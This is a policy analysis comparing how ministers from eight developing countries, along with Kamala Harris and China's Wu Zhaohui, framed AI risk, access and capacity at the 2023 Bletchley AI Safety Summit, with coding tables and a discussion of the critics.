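- "Ministry" means that the words come from the government's own account, even if the minister probably said them aloud too.
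- "Host" means that the government supplied them for a British press release.
- "Not found" means that no public statement of this kind has turned up. The delegate may still have raised the point in a closed room.

A speaker counts as naming catastrophic risk if they mention very large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, or people losing control of AI. If the speaker gives examples, those examples determine whether the statement counts. Welcoming outside help counts as asking for it. A complaint counts as an objection only if it is about this summit, its guest list or its text, because a complaint about technology governance in general could be aimed at anyone.

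This comparison leaves out agreement to the Declaration, since counting it would give all eight states the same answers. It also leaves out later remarks, including Chandrasekhar's briefing in Delhi on 3 November and everything Lula said afterwards.

| State | Catastrophe or loss of control | Present harms | Access | Capacity | Objection to summit or drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not found | Spoken | Not found | Not found | Not found (borderline) |
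| Indonesia | Not found (borderline) | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry |
| Philippines | Not found (borderline) | Not found | Not found | Host | Not found |
| Nigeria | Not found | Not found | Not found (borderline) | Host | Not found |
| Kenya | Not found | Not found | Not found | Host | Not found |
| Rwanda | Not found | Not found | Not found | Host | Not found |
| Brazil | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
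| Chile | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Nine of the 40 entries are positive. Of these, four are based on material from Indonesia's ministry, four on British press releases and one on news reports of a speech.

The evidence that India raised present harms is solid. Daily Excelsior's *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*, a Press Trust of India report, quotes Chandrasekhar at the plenary asking for "greater accountability of platforms on the issue of user harm". This quotation also clarifies the ANI agency's garbled version of the same sentence. India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023) reprints the Indian release for the second day, in which he says that more than 800 million Indians were online and had seen "very real harms caused by deep fakes and disinformation".

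Whether to count the borderline entries depends on how generously one reads a phrase. Batapa-Sigue wanted to guard against the misuse of AI, one of the two main risks the host identified, but she didn't indicate the scale of misuse in her statement in the UK government release. In Condia's report, Tijani spoke of "ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence" as something AI could create, but didn't ask anyone to provide it. ThePrint reported that Chandrasekhar called for a coalition of nations to shape technology. This could be a criticism of a British-run summit, but he didn't mention the summit. Counting all the borderline entries would bring the total to 13, and capacity would still be the most common request.

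### A worked case: Indonesia's "threats to humanity"

The other borderline entry is Indonesia's. In ANTARA's *It is the responsibility of humans to ensure that AI development will* (2023), Patria said that AI could pose "several threats to humanity", a phrase that would fit Sunak's Royal Society speech. The remark still goes under present harms because the examples decide the classification, and Patria's were faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing, copyright, job losses and data privacy. All of these can do serious damage, but none involves mass deaths or a system that its operators cannot stop.

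His last request was that people not use AI for harmful activities "that can pose a threat to mankind", but he gave no example. He could equally have meant a biological weapon or the fraud and deepfakes he had just listed, and the quoted wording is a translation. The table entry is "not found" because nothing else in the statement suggests he meant a threat as serious as a biological weapon.

Indonesia's remaining entries come from ANTARA, which reported that Patria asked for the transfer of AI technology (access) and for affirmative action to develop AI in developing countries (mostly capacity). He also proposed inviting all countries to discuss the wording of communiqués, which is an objection to the drafting. These entries are labelled "ministry" because ANTARA was working from written statements sent to Jakarta.

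### Did the ministers reject the framing, accept it or add to it?

Indonesia's second statement is the best evidence that ministers rejected the British framing. Patria objected to who had written the text and who had been invited, and he wanted technology that the summit was not offering. The empty first column is also consistent with rejection, because ministers who thought catastrophic risk was a distraction might well have politely ignored it.

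But Patria thanked Britain for holding the AI Safety Summit and asked for more countries to attend. Given that request, he probably didn't think the summit was about the wrong subject. Chandrasekhar's tone depended on where he was. On 2 November, according to India Education Diary, he saw "a growing consensus among all like-minded countries", but the next day, in Delhi, he described India's position as slightly different from most. The Indian release also lists the importance of aligning AI systems with human intentions as a main point of the Declaration, with no sign of disagreement.

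The agenda may also explain the empty column. The UK government's summaries of the ministers' three sessions on the second day mention neither biological weapons nor loss of control, and the danger they describe in most detail is disinformation during elections. Ministers who kept to the subject that day, including those from rich countries, had few occasions to talk about catastrophe.

The main evidence that ministers simply accepted the British framing is the Declaration, including its sentence on catastrophic harm. Seven of the eight states then accepted more detailed warnings at Seoul. The Philippine technology department, in *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), presented the Seoul statement as building on Bletchley. Batapa-Sigue's remarks before the summit also fit this reading closely, since she wanted the benefits of AI, protection against misuse and common standards.

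If the ministers accepted the British framing, that would explain why they signed the declaration, but it fits poorly with their statements. Britain's distinctive claim was that severe risks from frontier AI deserved their own summit. If ministers had been persuaded of this, at least one would probably have repeated it, if only out of courtesy. None did, though Owalo of Kenya came closest when he spoke of preparedness for risks without specifying which ones.

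The remaining possibility is that ministers accepted the British framing and added claims about development. Six of the eight states have at least one positive entry, and five of those six asked for or welcomed help with capacity. Patria is the clearest case. According to one account of his remarks, he said that reducing the risks was the only way to prepare for AI's future, and he also asked for technology transfer. In the UK government's press release, Tijani said he wanted to work with "long-standing allies to deepen our capacity and knowledge".

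The weakness of this evidence is that four of the five entries for capacity come from British press releases, including three from a single release announcing money for capacity in Africa. The quotations show that the ministers welcomed the programme, but not that they raised development when delegates were discussing risk.

In the African case, too, the host, Britain, added to the focus on safety. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart of* (2024) described that focus as "narrow but important", and credited Britain with also considering how AI could benefit poorer countries. Ingabire was much more ambitious about what African countries should do with the help, but she was responding to a British offer.

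India fits this reading less well. Chandrasekhar added a claim about the liability of platforms, and he doesn't seem to have asked for any help. According to Daily Excelsior, he told the plenary that India's digital economy had grown from about 4.5 to 11 per cent of GDP, with a target of 20 per cent by 2025-26. India expected to become a major producer of digital technology.

Acceptance with additions describes Indonesia's position well and the Philippines' fairly well, and it is a plausible description for Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. India accepted the summit's purpose but emphasised harms that online platforms were already causing. The only evidence from the summit for Brazil and Chile is their agreement to the Declaration, which is consistent with either acceptance alone or acceptance with additions.

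### Kamala Harris in London

The most prominent guest from a rich country said the same things as these ministers, so the ministers' statements don't show that developing countries differed from Britain because they were developing countries.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, spoke at the United States embassy in London on 1 November, while the other delegates were at Bletchley. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with the dangers the British government had stressed. She mentioned cyber-attacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She called these "existential threats" profound and said they demanded global action. Both examples were of misuse, and she did not mention AI escaping human control.

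She then described other threats that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father who is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

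In this argument, "existential" first refers to the survival of humanity and later to the survival of someone's freedom, health or ordinary life. The later use amounts to saying that people should not have to wait for protection against harms that are already happening. That is a claim about priorities and has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. It could be right even if extinction would be incomparably worse, because the present harms are certain and governments could deal with many of them through existing law. But it doesn't settle how much effort should go to present harms and how much to the risk of extinction, and Harris avoided that question by saying that governments must manage all of them.

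Her examples also went beyond the summit's scope. Frontier models can produce deepfakes and disinformation, but an insurer's algorithm or a facial recognition system is usually a simpler tool built for a single task. Chandrasekhar had also gone beyond that scope at the plenary, where he wanted platforms to be accountable for user harm from "the broader general internet" as well as from AI.

The British government did not treat the speech as a rejection, at least in public. RNZ (2023), carrying a Reuters report, noted that Harris had mentioned the summit only briefly, but British officials denied any concern and said they wanted more voices in the debate. An official from the technology department added that Britain would prefer it "if guests didn't leave early". Sunak told Harris at Downing Street that day that her speech had been "incredibly significant" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice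 President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister*), though he was unlikely to criticise a guest in front of reporters. Still, if an American vice-president could widen the subject this far and count as a supporter of the summit, a milder remark from an Indonesian or Indian minister is weak evidence of dissent.

The summary of the roundtable on societal risks stretched the word "existential" in the same way as Harris did, but Britain itself had put societal risks on the agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed election disruption, bias, crime and global inequalities as topics for the session.

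According to the UK government's summary, participants in the roundtable on loss of control thought that current models did not present an existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule this out for future models. Many of them would have agreed with a minister who doubted that loss of control was imminent.

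### China and the "equal rights" to develop AI

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, made the fullest public case for developing countries at the opening plenary. He said all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. He also called for countries to share knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms.

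*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the delegation wanted developing countries to have more representation in the global governance of AI. The delegation also wanted countries to close the gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it, and to give development and security equal importance. The last point is close to what Chandrasekhar told reporters in Delhi two days later.

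Wu also talked about control. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that he wanted a system for testing and assessing AI. This puts him closer to the British agenda than any minister from the eight states, although China was left out of the testing agreement the next day.

Below are the answers to the same five questions for the two largest AI powers. For Harris, "spoken" refers to her speech at the US embassy in London.

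| Question | Harris, United States | Wu, China |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of control | Spoken | Spoken (borderline) |
| Present harms | Spoken | Not found |
| Access | Not found | Spoken |
| Capacity | Not found | Ministry or state media |
| Objection to summit or drafting | Not found | Not found (borderline) |

An equal right to develop AI can mean that no country should stop another from developing it, or that richer countries should help poorer ones to do so. China had an interest in the first, because American export controls restricted its purchases of advanced chips. Rwandans were free to train a frontier model but could not afford the computing power. The proposed open-source sharing would help them more than the right itself, though open release carries risks.

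It's also doubtful that Wu was speaking for the eight states. Before he spoke, China Daily, citing China's state broadcaster, expected him to reflect "the general concerns of the Global South". But none of the eight delegations is known to have asked him to speak for it, and Chandrasekhar spoke of a consensus among democratic nations, which would have excluded China.

### Was it a divide between North and South?

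The ministers mostly did not depart from the British framing on which risks matter. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described three camps. Some feared that AI could end the human species. Others, among whom Meta was well represented, were optimistic about the technology and thought its dangers fairly mild. The securo-pragmatists, as he called the group that included himself, saw a series of separate problems, from bias to biological weapons, that governments could manage if they thought them through.

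Everyone Martin names as an example worked in Europe or North America. He thought Harris had balanced remote and practical risks "a little more deftly" than Sunak. So by his account, the argument about catastrophe was within the rich countries, and a minister from Nigeria or Indonesia could have joined any camp. Tijani and Chandrasekhar sometimes sounded like optimists, but Chandrasekhar's insistence on liability would suit a securo-pragmatist, since Martin also wanted the makers of insecure systems to be liable for them.

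Martin treated global inclusion as a separate challenge. He thought governments representing most of the world's people would not willingly go along with what risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion. Nigeria and Brazil, he thought, would want a greater say, and India was very aware of its market power.

The tables support this distinction, though they include only two comparison countries. The statements from India, Indonesia and the United States mention present harms. Requests for access and capacity come only from countries that the Group of 77 counted as members at the time, including China, whose government disputes its membership. Harris promised to work with governments "from the Global North to the Global South" on safety and equity, but she had no reason to ask for computing power or representation.

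Even on power and technology, income was not a perfect guide. Singapore, a member of the Group of 77, was in the small group that agreed on testing. The countries in that group were rich and on good terms with Washington. Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland were also rich, but their ministers could attend only the same sessions as those of the eight states. They may have minded less, because the European Union represented all of them except Switzerland in the testing group.

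### Did frontier risk crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the summit often argued that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes took attention away from people AI was already harming, many of them in poorer countries. Chinasa Okolo made the most specific version of this criticism at the Brookings event in Washington on 13 November 2023. In opening remarks at one of the morning roundtables at Bletchley, Okolo had complained that the debate neglected the workers who label data and moderate content. Okolo compared this work, much of which is done in the Global South, to colonial extraction.

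Okolo also doubted that training more people would be enough. The United States was encouraging AI specialists to immigrate, so a programme that trained them in Africa or Southeast Asia might end up supplying American companies. This is a serious problem for capacity building, the most common request in the table. It needs local jobs and computing power as well as courses, or the people it trains will leave.

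Miranda Bogen, of the US-based Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to how the summit defined the problem. Civil society groups had published a joint statement calling the framing too narrow. Bogen was pleasantly surprised that delegates did discuss present harms, but thought they looked for technical solutions, such as better tests of models, and paid too little attention to how hospitals and other institutions would use the models. Bogen added that very simple models could also "wreak havoc on people's lives", and that a summit limited to the most capable models would miss these.

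Donelan had answered this criticism earlier at the same event. She wanted the summit to add to the international conversation and not cut across it. Other international bodies were already working on AI, but none focused exclusively on the frontier, which she called "the missing piece of the puzzle". She said the summit had covered societal harms such as bias and disinformation alongside misuse and loss of control, and that she had personally led the discussion of elections. Asked about successes and failures, she did not accept there had been any failure.

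Her answer is more consistent than it may sound, because "frontier" describes a kind of model, and a frontier model can both write election propaganda and help an attacker. But her answer doesn't address Bogen's point about simple models. It also works better for Britain than for most of the eight states, which belonged to few of the other international bodies.

To show that Britain's worry about catastrophe crowded out other concerns, a critic has to identify something that developing countries would have had if Britain had worried less. Martin gives a reason to think such crowding out can happen if attention is limited. A decade or two earlier, he writes, governments feared a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and put effort into a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data every day.

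The comparison shows that governments can make this mistake, but not that they made it at Bletchley. Martin also points out that the alternative to Bletchley "was not a better summit". Without fear of frontier AI, Britain might have held no meeting, and Kenya would have gained nothing from that. Britain also announced £80 million for AI in Africa on the opening day. The crowding out is easier to see in the diplomatic results, because the Declaration has an agenda for frontier risk but none for development.

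The scientific work that followed covered a broader range of risks. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), Bengio's international report deals with malicious use, malfunctions (including bias and loss of control) and systemic risks (including job losses, concentrated markets and threats to privacy). Even the UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023) included "societal risks" among the dangers that governments and companies would test for. Critics had therefore won much of the argument about present harms, but recognising these risks did not give any country more computing power.

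### The argument that safety helps development

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) tried to remove the conflict altogether by arguing that poorer countries need safety and security to innovate. "Global Majority" is a newer term with roughly the same meaning as Global South. They gave two reasons: these countries have fewer resources to absorb a shock, and people adopt technology they trust. Their argument is close to Donelan's claim that addressing the risks would unlock the opportunities, but applied to countries that would mostly use other people's models.

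Their best example is the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which they say cost about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. If AI makes such attacks easier, a small country could lose far more than it would have spent on prevention. They also write that cybercrime cost African countries 10 per cent of their GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". One of these figures must be wrong, because Africa's combined GDP was in the trillions of dollars, so $4.12 billion would be well under 1 per cent.

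Wiaterek and her co-authors also cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, which spread widely because people trusted it with their money. This is good evidence that reliability helps a product succeed, but it has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They define AI safety to include everything from bias to catastrophic misuse, and most of their evidence concerns the more everyday problems in that range.

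Kenyans get most of the benefit if Kenya secures its payment systems, whereas research into loss of control benefits the whole world, and Kenya has no authority over the laboratories that would have to use the results. A poor country could reasonably leave richer ones to pay for most of that research. But it has a strong interest in being present when those countries decide how much risk to accept. The article also argues this, and Patria made much the same argument in 2023.

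African governments had not taken up the wider argument by 2025. Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge that the Africa Declaration on AI, which came out of a summit in Kigali that year, emphasised AI's potential for development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk.
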